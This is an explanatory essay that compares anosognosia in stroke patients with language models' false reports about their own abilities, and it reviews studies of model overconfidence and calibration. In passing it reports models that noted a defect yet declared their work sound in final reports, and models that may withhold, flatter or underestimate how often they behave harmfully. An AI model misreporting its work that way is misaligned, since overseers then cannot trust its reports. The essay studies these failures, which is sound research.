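# Anosognosia and AI self-knowledge: when language models misreport their own abilities

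## Anosognosia and false self-reports by language models

Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own disability, caused by brain damage or disease. Its best-known form is anosognosia for hemiplegia, the denial of paralysis on one side of the body, usually after a stroke in the right half of the brain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also make confident false statements about what they can do, what they have done and how they would behave. Some researchers now apply the clinical term to models, as in the title of *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a paper on models whose weights are stored in fewer bits than usual.

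One patient in *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* was a 63-year-old man who had lost all movement in his left arm and leg after a brain haemorrhage five weeks earlier. He complained of nothing, though he could not understand why nobody helped him get up to walk. When the doctor asked whether his left hand could move, he grabbed it with his right hand and shook it hard. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) gave Google's language model Gemma the role of a flight attendant's assistant and presented it with a passenger who had a coffee burn. Gemma, which outputs text and has no hand, replied that it was going to "gently fan your arm with my hand".

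Both answers claim an ability that is missing. Some patients who deny their paralysis still avoid tasks that need two hands, as if they knew about it. The man's puzzlement about the missing help may come from such knowledge, or only from what people expect of a hospital. A language model's choices or internal states might also reflect knowledge of its limits that its statements lack. If they don't, its false self-reports resemble anosognosia only in their wording.

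### Anosognosia and its neighbours

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski proposed the word "anosognosia" on 11 June 1914 at the Neurological Society in Paris (Viader, *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*). He had seen two women with paralysis of the left side who "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of it (translated in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*). When he asked one patient to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, "just as if the request concerned someone else" (quoted in Azouvi and Peskine, *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*). Babinski left out patients with dementia or marked intellectual decline. He also considered whether his patients were pretending and concluded that they were not, according to Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025) in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*.

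Clinicians usually grade the condition from 0 to 3. A patient who mentions the paralysis unprompted scores 0. A patient who does not acknowledge it even after the examiner has demonstrated it scores 3, as the man with the haemorrhage did. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, put its frequency after damage to the right hemisphere at 15% to 54%, depending on the method of assessment. It often fades within weeks. It can also be selective. One of Babinski's patients complained of an old phlebitis while ignoring her paralysis.

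Anton syndrome is a form of anosognosia in which people blinded by damage to the back of the brain, rather than to the eyes, deny that they are blind. Langer and Bogousslavsky retell Seneca's story of a woman who suddenly went blind and kept asking her keeper to take her out because, she said, the house was dark. Patients may also describe people and objects that are not there, which makes the syndrome the closer match for a mirage, where a model describes an image it never received.

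Babinski also coined the term anosodiaphoria, for patients who admit their deficit but do not seem to mind it. A 69-year-old woman in the *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation* study, whose left side was completely paralysed, conceded after insistent questioning that her arm did not move well, "but anyway I'm not left-handed". *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) applies the term to language models working under orchestration, as parts of a larger team. The models had noted a defect in their own words, yet declared the work sound in the final report. Anosognosia would be the wrong term, because the models had recognised the defect but gave it no weight when they composed the report.

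Psychological denial is harder to separate from anosognosia. StatPearls' *Anosognosia* (2023) describes denial as a defence in which a person avoids or rejects information that causes stress or pain, often admitting the deficit but playing down its consequences. For about three decades from the 1950s, many psychiatrists explained anosognosia as denial. The main argument against them is that anosognosia is more common after right-hemisphere strokes, even though a paralysed left arm is no harder to bear than a paralysed right one. One review that Langer and Bogousslavsky cite found it in 28% to 85% of patients with right-hemisphere strokes and in 0% to 17% of those with left-hemisphere strokes. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because left-hemisphere damage often impairs language and interviews then miss cases. Beccherle and colleagues describe a test that uses drawings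 of everyday actions instead, and it detected anosognosia in 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage.

Confabulation is a false account that fills a gap in what the speaker can access, given without intent to deceive. Shreeve (1995) reports in *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* that the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran asked a 76-year-old stroke patient, Mrs. M., to point at a student with her paralysed left hand, which she had just said she could use. She did not move. When asked why, she answered, "Because I didn't want to." Anosognosia is the lack of awareness of a deficit, and a patient who has it may confabulate when a doctor asks about the deficit. Lee similarly compares the models' claims to confabulation because the model narrates an action it never performed, rather than retrieving a wrong fact.

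After damage to the visual cortex, some people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still guess well above chance what is there. This condition, called blindsight, is the reverse of anosognosia, in which patients claim an ability they have lost. In both conditions, people describe their own abilities incorrectly.

### How a language model produces a statement about itself

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, from the conversation so far, and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The model generates statements about itself by the same process as statements about any other subject.

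A language model first learns which continuations are likely from pretraining on books, web pages and code. In that text, people describe AI systems, real and fictional, but describe themselves far more. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, in this case dialogues in which an assistant answers well. After that, they usually adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer or that follow a set of written principles. Which continuation is likely also depends on the instructions for the particular deployment and on hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. As Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?*, nobody in this process checks the model's statements against its internal states.

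Šekrst traced the stock denial of consciousness back through these stages in two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published intermediate versions and training data. The denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the example dialogues, which amount to roughly 0.6 billion tokens against some 4 trillion in pretraining. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo model for its own diary, it described a typical human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it produced AI-style content in 12 of 25 entries. Most of the trained self-description did not appear without the hidden turn markers. These models are small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and commercial assistants have had far more training after pretraining, so the assistants' self-descriptions may well be more consistent.

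Lee's results show how much the instructions and the scene can affect what larger models claim they can do. Lee tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, in 17 scenes, with 100 sessions per model in each scene, or 13,600 in all. Lee then counted replies in which the model claimed or offered an action it had no means of taking, such as calling the police. In a bar where two customers argued in front of the assistant, the rate was between 61% and 100%. When one customer described the same kind of incident alone, five of the eight models made such claims in at most 1% of sessions. When one person described violence by a partner, no model made such claims, and the models suggested a crisis hotline in 76% to 100% of replies. The models had the same abilities in every scene. Lee's explanation is that the role came without stated limits and that safety training had supplied a ready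 response only for partner violence. Some replies may also be role-play, which Lee suspects of Grok 4.5. In a scene with a burned passenger, that model claimed to give physical help in none of the sessions where the passenger spoke alone and in all of those where a crew member joined in.

Statements produced in this way can still be true, and the model may have some basis for them. A model's activations feed into its output, so its internal states can in principle affect what it says about them. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) lists experiments in which models gained some access to their own properties, for instance by learning to predict features of their own answers better than chance. But a given statement may not depend on the state it describes. Šekrst accepts a self-report as evidence for what it asserts only if it is about the system producing it, rather than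 a character or people in general, and the state it describes helped to cause it.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, apply a similar causal test to two cases. A model's description of how it wrote a poem or story fails the test, however plausible it sounds. A correct estimate of its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, passes as a minimal case of introspection. The model can work out the temperature from traces it leaves in the text. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites the objection that a report can be correct without depending on the internal state it describes, as when a model gives its own size correctly because the figure was in its training data.

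### Explicit reports and implicit measures

An explicit report is a patient's or model's answer to a question about its state or ability. An implicit measure is evidence of what the patient or model registers, gathered without asking, such as choices, delays or internal states. Azouvi and Peskine mention patients who deny any weakness yet stay in hospital without ever trying to leave their chair on their own. For a model, the counterpart might be turning down a task on which failure has serious consequences, after saying it could do it. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations. A dissociation is a conflict between two measures that ought to agree.

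Implicit measures also have weaknesses. A patient may stay in the chair because a nurse told them to, rather than because they know of their deficit. A model may decline a task because of how the offer was worded, and a probe that predicts failure may be detecting how hard the question looks, which an outsider could judge as well. The explicit and implicit measures also have to concern the same deficit in the same situation. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites evidence that whether a model's self-reports predict its behaviour depends on whether researchers elicit both in the same context. A mismatch between a questionnaire and a later task in a different setting is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

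### Four explanations of a false self-report

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, predicting more success on average than it achieved. A result like that could have at least four causes.

The system may have no internal signal of the deficit. If so, its choices should be as overconfident as its words, and a probe should predict its failures no better than someone who sees only the task. Rephrasing the question or rewarding candour should not make its self-reports more accurate, but new information should, such as a record of past failures or a plain statement of what the system cannot do. Some patients may also lack such a signal, since Langer and Bogousslavsky note that not everyone with anosognosia shows implicit awareness.

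Another possibility is that an internal signal of the deficit exists but does not reach the report. Of the four explanations, only this one matches anosognosia with implicit knowledge, in which a patient denies the paralysis but avoids two-handed tasks. If it is correct, the system should make cautious choices or carry a readable internal signal while confidently misreporting its abilities. The report should stay wrong even when the system has nothing to gain from it, and a little training that connects the signal to the answer might correct it quickly. The experiments in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) come close to this pattern. An injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour and remained readable at the point where the answer forms, and the model could learn to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls,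 apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Because the researchers injected the state themselves, the result shows that a signal can fail to reach the report, but not that a model's real deficits produce such a signal. A milder version of this explanation is a high reporting threshold, where the signal reaches the report but must be strong before the model mentions a problem.

A third possibility is that the system withholds or flatters, which requires no human-like motive, only training that favoured some answers over others. DeTure, in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, questioned 115 models and argues that training has taught many of them to deny or hedge about their own states. Implicit measures cannot distinguish withholding from a blocked signal, because in both cases the system has knowledge that its answer leaves out. Unlike a blocked signal, withholding should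 produce answers that change with the rewards, the persona or the grammatical person of the question, and errors that lean towards whatever training favoured. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) observed such a lean in *Strangers to Themselves*, where models estimated that they behave harmfully less often than a generic AI agent.

The last explanation is recitation, in which the model repeats a general description of systems like itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests how this could arise: training text is full of first-person reports, and a model can play a character that makes any of them. If a model recites, another model's self-description should predict its behaviour about as well as its own does, which is what Blandfort and Pawar found. Its reports should be accurate only where it is typical, and they should not change when someone damages or retrains that particular copy. They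 should also sometimes understate its abilities, since much of what people have written about AI describes weaker systems. Patients may also rely on an outdated description, though theirs is of themselves. StatPearls suggests that they cannot update their self-image, so they go on describing the body they had before the stroke.

These explanations are compatible. A system with no signal about its own abilities has to base its answers on something else, and a general description of AI is the obvious source. If a signal exists but is blocked, the system could use the same description in its place, which would be confabulation much like Mrs. M.'s. Comparing a model's answers with those of other models therefore helps to show where the answers come from, but only implicit measures can show whether the model also had better information.

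## Studies of patients: denial in words, knowledge in behaviour

Doctors diagnose anosognosia by comparing what patients say about their bodies with what an examiner or relative can see. A patient whose report is false may still have some knowledge of the paralysis. Researchers have looked for this knowledge in how quickly patients respond to certain sentences and in how they take hold of objects. They have found it in some patients but not in others, which makes it hard for any single theory to explain every case.

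### Measuring unawareness

The 0–3 scale comes from an interview that Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, which moves from general to specific questions. A patient scores 1 if they report the paralysis only when asked about the strength of their limbs, and 2 if they accept it only after a routine neurological examination has demonstrated it. Beccherle and colleagues list several ways these scores can mislead. A patient who is aware of the paralysis may not mention it because pain troubles them more, and one who has been through the interview several times may have learned which answers the examiner expects.

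The Visual Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment (VATA-M) depends less on conversation. Patients look at drawings of eight actions that need both hands and four that need both legs, and rate how well they could now perform each one. A caregiver rates the patient on the same actions, and the gap between the two totals measures unawareness. The gap can reach 36 points, with anything below 3.8 counted as normal awareness and anything above 16 as severe anosognosia. A few extra drawings, of one-handed and impossible actions, help the examiner spot answers that make no sense.

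Both methods measure only what patients say about themselves. In the motor unawareness assessment (MUNA), a battery of 40 items, the examiner also watches how patients perform certain actions. *The Motor Unawareness* (2021) introduced the test and reported results from 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Items whose scores rose and fell together formed five groups: explicit awareness of the motor deficit, implicit awareness of it, the sense of owning the limb, illusory movement, and emotional reactions. Because explicit and implicit awareness are separate factors, what a patient says is an imperfect guide to how the same patient acts. The implicit score probably rests on few observations, since its cut-off is 0.75 points, against 11 for the explicit score. Demographic, clinical and neuropsychological variables did not predict the total score, though they were related to particular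 components.

Estimates of how often anosognosia follows right-hemisphere damage range from 15% to 54%, largely because researchers have tested different patients, at different times, using different criteria. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, cites work in which the rate fell from 44% to 20% as time passed after the injury. Rates also depend on whether researchers recruit in acute wards, in rehabilitation hospitals or in the community. A study that counts everyone who does not mention the paralysis unprompted will report a higher rate than one that counts only patients who deny it after a demonstration. The result also depends on which question the examiner asks, because some patients concede that they have trouble moving the hand and then say that they manage all their daily activities. A patient may even describe the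 paralysis correctly and deny it a few moments later in the same conversation.

### Signs of knowledge in delays and grips

Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, compared what patients said about short sentences with how fast they responded to them. All 14 patients had right-hemisphere strokes and paralysis on the left, which seven denied and seven acknowledged. The sentences were about disability, other unpleasant themes or neutral topics. In the implicit task, patients had to hold back the word that would automatically complete each sentence. In the explicit task, they rated how far the same sentences applied to them.

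The anosognosic patients denied that the disability sentences had anything to do with them. Yet, relative to neutral sentences, the disability sentences slowed them more than other unpleasant sentences did, and more than they slowed the aware patients. Six of the seven anosognosic patients showed this difference from the aware group individually. The ratings and the delays concern the same sentences, so a difference in material cannot explain the conflict between them. General distress is also an unlikely cause, because the other unpleasant sentences had a smaller effect. The delays are still weak evidence of what the patients knew. They show that disability is a loaded subject for these patients, but not whether the patients had registered that the left arm does not move or only that something is badly wrong.

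Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients*, asked 12 anosognosic patients to pick up a saucepan, a basin, a tea tray with six glasses, an umbrella and a long rod, and to hold each one level. A person can hold such an object by both ends with two working hands, but has to grip it near the middle with only one. All 12 patients said they could use both hands. The researchers measured where the right hand landed, as a percentage of the object's length from its right end, and counted an average above 25% as implicit awareness.

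Five patients met that criterion, with averages of 25%, 27%, 28%, 29% and 40%. Many people with right-hemisphere strokes also have spatial neglect, a tendency to ignore the left side of space, which might have kept the hand on the right. Moro and colleagues therefore tested five patients who had neglect but knew they were paralysed. These patients gripped the objects at 43% to 50%, so neglect does not explain the grips at the right-hand end.

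Four of the five patients who passed barely cleared the threshold, which weakens the evidence for hidden knowledge. One of them had acknowledged the paralysis of both arm and leg in a long interview, and had denied only its effects on everyday activities. Another averaged 27% because of a grip at 43% on the umbrella, but took the saucepan at less than 10%. Five of the seven patients below the threshold also moved inwards for the umbrella or the rod. Moro and colleagues suggest that the length of these two objects drew the patients' attention to the left, and the same could have happened in some of the patients who passed.

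The same 12 patients also tried five two-handed actions, such as tying a knot, clapping and dealing cards, and judged their ability before, during and after each attempt. Three patients showed emergent awareness, meaning that they recognised the deficit only when they tried to act. This count is a poor measure of how common emergent awareness is, because the researchers set the threshold at the top quarter of the group's own scores. Some patients' awareness still changed strikingly. One 78-year-old woman recognised the problem before or during all five attempts.

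None of these three patients had shown implicit awareness in the gripping task. Two of them had gripped every object at its far right end, as if the left hand would take the other end. Across the group, patients who scored well on one task tended to score badly on the other (a correlation of −0.68). Knowledge that guides the hand therefore seems to do little to help patients report a failure, although 12 patients are too few to be confident of this.

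Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, studied a larger group of 30 patients with right-brain damage. They measured explicit awareness with the VATA-M questionnaire and watched how patients approached tasks usually done with two hands but possible with one. Some patients who denied their paralysis approached the tasks with one hand, but most acted as if they could use both. Cocchini and colleagues also found the reverse pattern, in which patients acknowledged the deficit in words but did not allow for it in action. Moro and colleagues object that the questionnaire and the tasks may have differed in difficulty, so they compared patients' words and grip within a single task.

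Moro and colleagues report a reverse case of their own, a 73-year-old man who scored only 1 out of 23 for unawareness in the interview but gripped most of the objects at the right-hand end. The case is ambiguous because he also said during the gripping task that he could use both hands. His words and grip therefore agreed during the task, and both conflicted with his interview answers.

### Behaviour that agrees with the denial

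A patient's movements can also be evidence of the false belief. When people draw a straight line with one hand while drawing circles with the other, the line bulges into an oval. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012) used this effect in *‘Moving’ a paralysed hand*. Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, attribute it to the brain's representation of the two actions rather than to the movements themselves. If so, intending to draw circles with a paralysed hand should be enough to distort the line the other hand draws.

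The participants wore blindfolds and drew vertical lines on a tablet with the right hand for 12 seconds per trial. In some trials they also had to draw circles with the left hand. Ten were healthy, five had paralysis and knew it, three had paralysis and denied it, and two had motor neglect, a condition in which people can move the left hand but hardly ever do so unprompted. The three anosognosic patients drew ovals with the right hand about as pronounced as those of the healthy participants, although their left hands did not move. The aware patients and those with motor neglect showed no such effect. When participants only had to imagine drawing the circles, the lines did not change reliably in any group.

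The ovals show that anosognosic patients really intend to move the paralysed hand, not that they know it is paralysed. Garbarini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which amputees who vividly felt a phantom hand moving showed a similar effect, though they knew the hand was gone. A person can therefore produce ovals whether or not they know the hand is not moving. The aware patients probably drew straight lines because they had stopped trying to move the left hand.

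Garbarini and colleagues also gave the three anosognosic patients everyday two-handed tasks like those Cocchini's group had used. None showed implicit knowledge. Neither did two anosognosic patients in Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues (2013), *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*. The aware patients in that study clamped a bottle between their legs before opening it. The anosognosic patients put the right hand on the cap and turned it as if the left hand were holding the bottle. Given a tray, aware patients slid the right hand under the middle, while anosognosic patients took one handle and left the other for their paralysed left hand.

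Six in seven anosognosic patients showed implicit knowledge in delayed responses, five in 12 showed it in their grips, and none showed it in everyday actions in either of Garbarini's small groups. Delays may be the more sensitive measure, or the patients may have differed. Either way, many patients act on their false belief as consistently as they state it.

Researchers have also used bets as an implicit measure. A review, *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury*, describes a task in which stroke patients picked the largest circle, then either bet on their answer, winning or losing three points, or took one point for certain. Implicit monitoring was scored as the proportion of trials on which they bet, and stroke patients scored lower than healthy people. A low score might reflect caution rather than poor knowledge of one's own performance.

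### Judging other people and watching oneself

If patients denied their paralysis because they no longer understood what paralysis involves, they would misjudge other paralysed people too. Moro and colleagues asked 11 of their patients whether they could do ten things, including dressing, cutting meat, driving and dancing. Ten to 15 minutes later, they asked the same questions about another paralysed patient, who sat in front of them in a wheelchair. Three patients made mistakes only about themselves, and two of these claimed they could do all ten things. A fourth showed nearly the same pattern, with one mistake about the other patient. The remaining seven misjudged both themselves and the other patient to some degree.

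Beccherle and colleagues describe a 2018 test by Cocchini and colleagues with a similar result. Patients saw pairs of drawings, one of a one-handed task and one of a two-handed task, and chose the easier task. They answered like healthy people when asked how complex the actions were in general, but 31% of 73 brain-damaged patients gave distorted answers when asked which action they would find easier in their present condition. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Besharati, Forkel and colleagues, 2014) cites work in which some patients also admitted more when the examiner asked in a conspiratorial tone, or asked how the examiner would manage in the patient's state.

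If patients can recognise paralysis in someone else, they might recognise their own when they see it from the outside. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) covers three studies in which patients watched a video of themselves. In the first, by Fotopoulou and colleagues (2009), the only patient regained awareness immediately and permanently. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that Besharati and colleagues (2015) tried the method on two patients, 15 and 89 days after their strokes. Both regained awareness of the paralysis. Allum and colleagues (2024) saw a dramatic effect in one more patient, but the anosognosia came back.

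This evidence comes from only four patients, with no control group. Anosognosia often fades within weeks, so the patient at 15 days might have recovered anyway, though spontaneous recovery does not explain an immediate change well. Evidence on other treatments is also limited. The nine studies in Kim and colleagues' review included 24 patients in total, and most of the studies had only one or two.

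Patients can look at the motionless arm at any time, so it is not obvious why a recording should help. Kim and colleagues suggest that it helps because patients see themselves from the outside, and because they watch after acting rather than during it. A 2008 experiment, which Moro and colleagues describe, suggests why the delay could matter. Fotopoulou and colleagues hid the patient's paralysed arm, put a lifelike rubber hand in its place, and asked the patient whether the rubber hand moved. Anosognosic patients were mostly accurate, but when they had just tried to raise their own arm, they often reported movement in a rubber hand that had stayed still. The intention to move seems to have outweighed what they saw. A person watching a recording is not trying to make the movement, so no such intention interferes.

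### Theories of anosognosia

Several theories start from a model of how the brain checks its own movements. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts how the movement should feel. A process called the comparator then checks this prediction against feedback from the limb, and a mismatch alerts the person that something has gone wrong. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010), in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, review three proposals about where this check fails. Kenneth Heilman suggested that patients no longer form the intention to move, so the brain makes no prediction for the feedback to contradict. Chris Frith and colleagues argued that patients still form the intention and the prediction, but the feedback does not arrive. Anna Berti and colleagues proposed that the comparator itself is damaged.

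Heilman's proposal has the least support. In 1994 his group recorded muscle activity in a man with anosognosia as he tried to squeeze with his weak hand, and found that the chest muscles that normally contract during the effort did not. Berti and colleagues doubt the diagnosis, because the man could squeeze a little. They later tested a fully paralysed patient and found activity in the upper back and neck muscles on the paralysed side when the patient tried to reach. The oval lines drawn by all three of Garbarini's patients are also evidence that the intention to move was intact.

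Lost sensory feedback makes paralysis harder to notice, but it does not explain why many patients deny it. Moro and colleagues recorded no sensory deficit in five of their 12 anosognosic patients, but did record one in four of their 12 aware patients. Inattention to the left side does not fully explain the denial either. Gainotti (2026) notes in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that patients with neglect still deny the weakness when an examiner shows them the limb in the right half of space.

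Damage to the comparator is a good explanation for patients who insist that they have just moved. They intend the movement and predict how it will feel, but no error signal corrects them. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient whose anosognosia lifted while doctors passed a weak current through the right premotor cortex, an area involved in planning and monitoring movement. Awareness returned only when the patient attempted the action with open eyes, which is when a comparator would have both a prediction and visual feedback to compare.

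The theory has trouble explaining the patients who gripped objects near the middle. Moro and colleagues reason that the comparator may still work in these patients, in which case the fault must lie between detecting the mismatch and knowing about it. A broken comparator also poorly explains what patients say when they are not trying to move. Bottini and colleagues suggest that patients who admit a failure once they have tried to act may have a different problem from those who claim success. The first group's initial denial could be close to recitation, drawn from general knowledge that arms move and from memories of life before the stroke.

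Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn, who argued for motivated denial in the 1950s, interviewed relatives and found that before falling ill, anosognosic patients had relied on denial more than aware patients had (summarised in *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*). In an editorial, Gainotti also favours a motivational explanation, in which the stroke damages a system for regulating emotion and leaves patients unable to tolerate bad news. His example is the man in Allum and colleagues' study. The video had made the man aware of his paralysis, but this distressed him so much that after several sessions he tried to avoid any more.

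Besharati and colleagues tested the role of emotion in eight anosognosic and eight aware patients. The patients took a sentence-completion test unrelated to movement, and the researchers praised them during the easy part and criticised them during the hard part. They asked about the paralysis before and after each part. The anosognosic patients became more aware of their paralysis after criticism but not after praise. If denial were purely a defence against distress, one would expect it to strengthen when patients feel worse. Motivated denial also requires that patients have the knowledge they are avoiding, and the slow responses to disability sentences are consistent with their having it. But a patient has no obvious motive for turning a bottle cap one-handed while nobody holds the bottle, so motivated denial is at most a partial explanation for patients who show no knowledge in their behaviour.

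Two-factor accounts of delusions distinguish the reason a patient fails to notice the paralysis from the reason the false belief survives later evidence. The "discovery" theory that Langer and Bogousslavsky describe is similar. On this theory, people don't directly feel a loss of sensation and have to infer it by observing themselves, so someone who also has a cognitive impairment may never discover it. Moro's anosognosic patients did worse than the aware ones on tests of general cognition and frontal-lobe function, which fits this theory. But within the anosognosic group, general cognitive scores were unrelated to the severity of the denial. One of Garbarini's three patients had normal touch, a normal sense of limb position and full visual fields, and scored 29 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test.

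The second factor could be narrower than general cognitive decline, though, and affect only the ability to revise beliefs about one's own body. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a 27-year-old man who still denied his paralysis more than a year after a head injury. When an examiner asked him to lift the arm, he strained hard and exclaimed, "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but the insight did not last. He could evidently detect the failure, so his difficulty was in retaining what he had learned. Besharati and colleagues propose a mechanism of this kind, in which damage to the insula and the striatum, two regions deep in the brain, weakens signals from the body so much that beliefs from before the stroke prevail.

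The psychologist Daniel Schacter's 1990 account addresses implicit knowledge most directly. He proposed that specialised systems in the brain, such as those for movement or memory, pass their results to a separate system for conscious awareness. If damage cuts the link from one of them, the person can still act on its information but cannot report it. This differs from an older disconnection theory, in which the speaking left hemisphere loses contact with the right. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou count that theory among the explanations that failed direct tests. Schacter's broken link would explain why a patient can deny paralysis while gripping a tray in the middle, and why someone can be unaware of one deficit and fully aware of another. It is also the clearest clinical counterpart to a language model having a signal that does not reach its report.

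Schacter's account does not explain the patients who both say and act as if they could move, unless their damage also prevents the information from arising or from guiding action. Lesion studies give conflicting hints about where such damage might be. Moro and colleagues linked a lack of implicit awareness mainly to damage in deep frontal white matter, and also to damage in the middle temporal cortex. In Fotopoulou and colleagues' experiment, the one anosognosic patient without implicit awareness had more damage at the surface, mostly in the frontal lobes.

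## Asking models how likely they are to succeed

The VATA-M questionnaire compares a patient's rating of each action with a caregiver's. Researchers don't need a caregiver's rating to test a language model, because they can ask the model for the probability that it will complete a task and then run the task. By repeating this over hundreds of tasks, they can find out whether the stated probabilities are too high overall, and whether they are higher for the tasks the model completes than for the ones it fails.

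### How to score a forecast

Suppose a model faces N tasks. For each task i it states a probability of success, pᵢ. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate:

Overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated outcome occurs. Of all the tasks with a forecast near 0.8, about 80% should succeed. To measure this, researchers sort the forecasts into bands, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average forecast p̄ in each band b with the success rate ȳ. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each band weighted by its number of tasks, n:

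ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

None of these measures isolates discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. The usual measure of that is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

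AUROC = P(p_success > p_failure) + ½ P(p_success = p_failure)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so subtracting 0.2 from all of them leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model solves five of ten tasks, having forecast a 0.9 chance of success for each task it solved and 0.8 for each one it failed. Its average forecast is 0.85 and its success rate is 0.5, so its overconfidence is 0.35. The squared error is 0.01 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, which gives a Brier score of 0.325. Forecasting 0.5 for every task would have given a better score. But the AUROC is 1, because the success has the higher forecast in all 25 pairs of a success and a failure. Someone who took the forecasts literally would expect the model to succeed at nearly everything, but someone who knew its record could predict every failure by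 treating 0.8 as a forecast of failure.

A high AUROC therefore means that a model's forecasts help predict which tasks it will fail, but the forecasts may not depend on knowledge of its own abilities. Hard tasks often look hard, and a different model given the same task descriptions might rank them just as well.

### Forecasts by the model doing the work

Kadavath and colleagues asked an early version of this question in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They measured models' "probability that I know" the answer and found that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. The models answered these questions in one go, mostly from memory.

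In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. For each task, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt, told it not to solve the task yet, and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". They asked for the code in a separate prompt. Models that normally reason at length before answering had to respond without doing so, because they could otherwise have solved the task before making the forecast.

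Every model was overconfident despite the warning, but most predicted which tasks they would succeed at better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5). Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest to the strongest Claude model, but not among the Llama or GPT models. More capable models therefore do not reliably make better forecasts.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models make better forecasts once they have started work. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in existing software. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five Claude, could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, they had to estimate their chance of eventually succeeding. The instructions said that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not success at the task, and so gave the models no reason to inflate them.

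All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' forecasts rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. Their AUROC therefore improved at first, then fell below its starting value as the forecasts for the failed tasks caught up with those for the solved ones. For these models, a long record of activity seems to have raised the forecast whether or not they were making progress. Several of them separated successes from failures much better when prompted at the end to look back at the finished fix. Letting a model reason at length did not improve its forecasts.

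### Forecasts by a second copy of the model

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026), GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Separate copies of each model then estimated its chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, some saw a partial record of the attempt, and some saw the finished change. In a final version, the prompt told the copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The copies could read the code but not run it. The table gives the average forecast, followed by the AUROC.

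| Point at which the copy made its forecast | GPT-5.2 Codex (35% solved) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% solved) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%; 0.62 | 99%; 0.53 | 64%; 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%; 0.53 | 87%; 0.49 | 58%; 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63%; 0.51 | 80%; 0.64 | 37%; 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47%; 0.53 | 67%; 0.64 | 17%; 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%; 0.58 | 77%; 0.51 | 61%; 0.55 |
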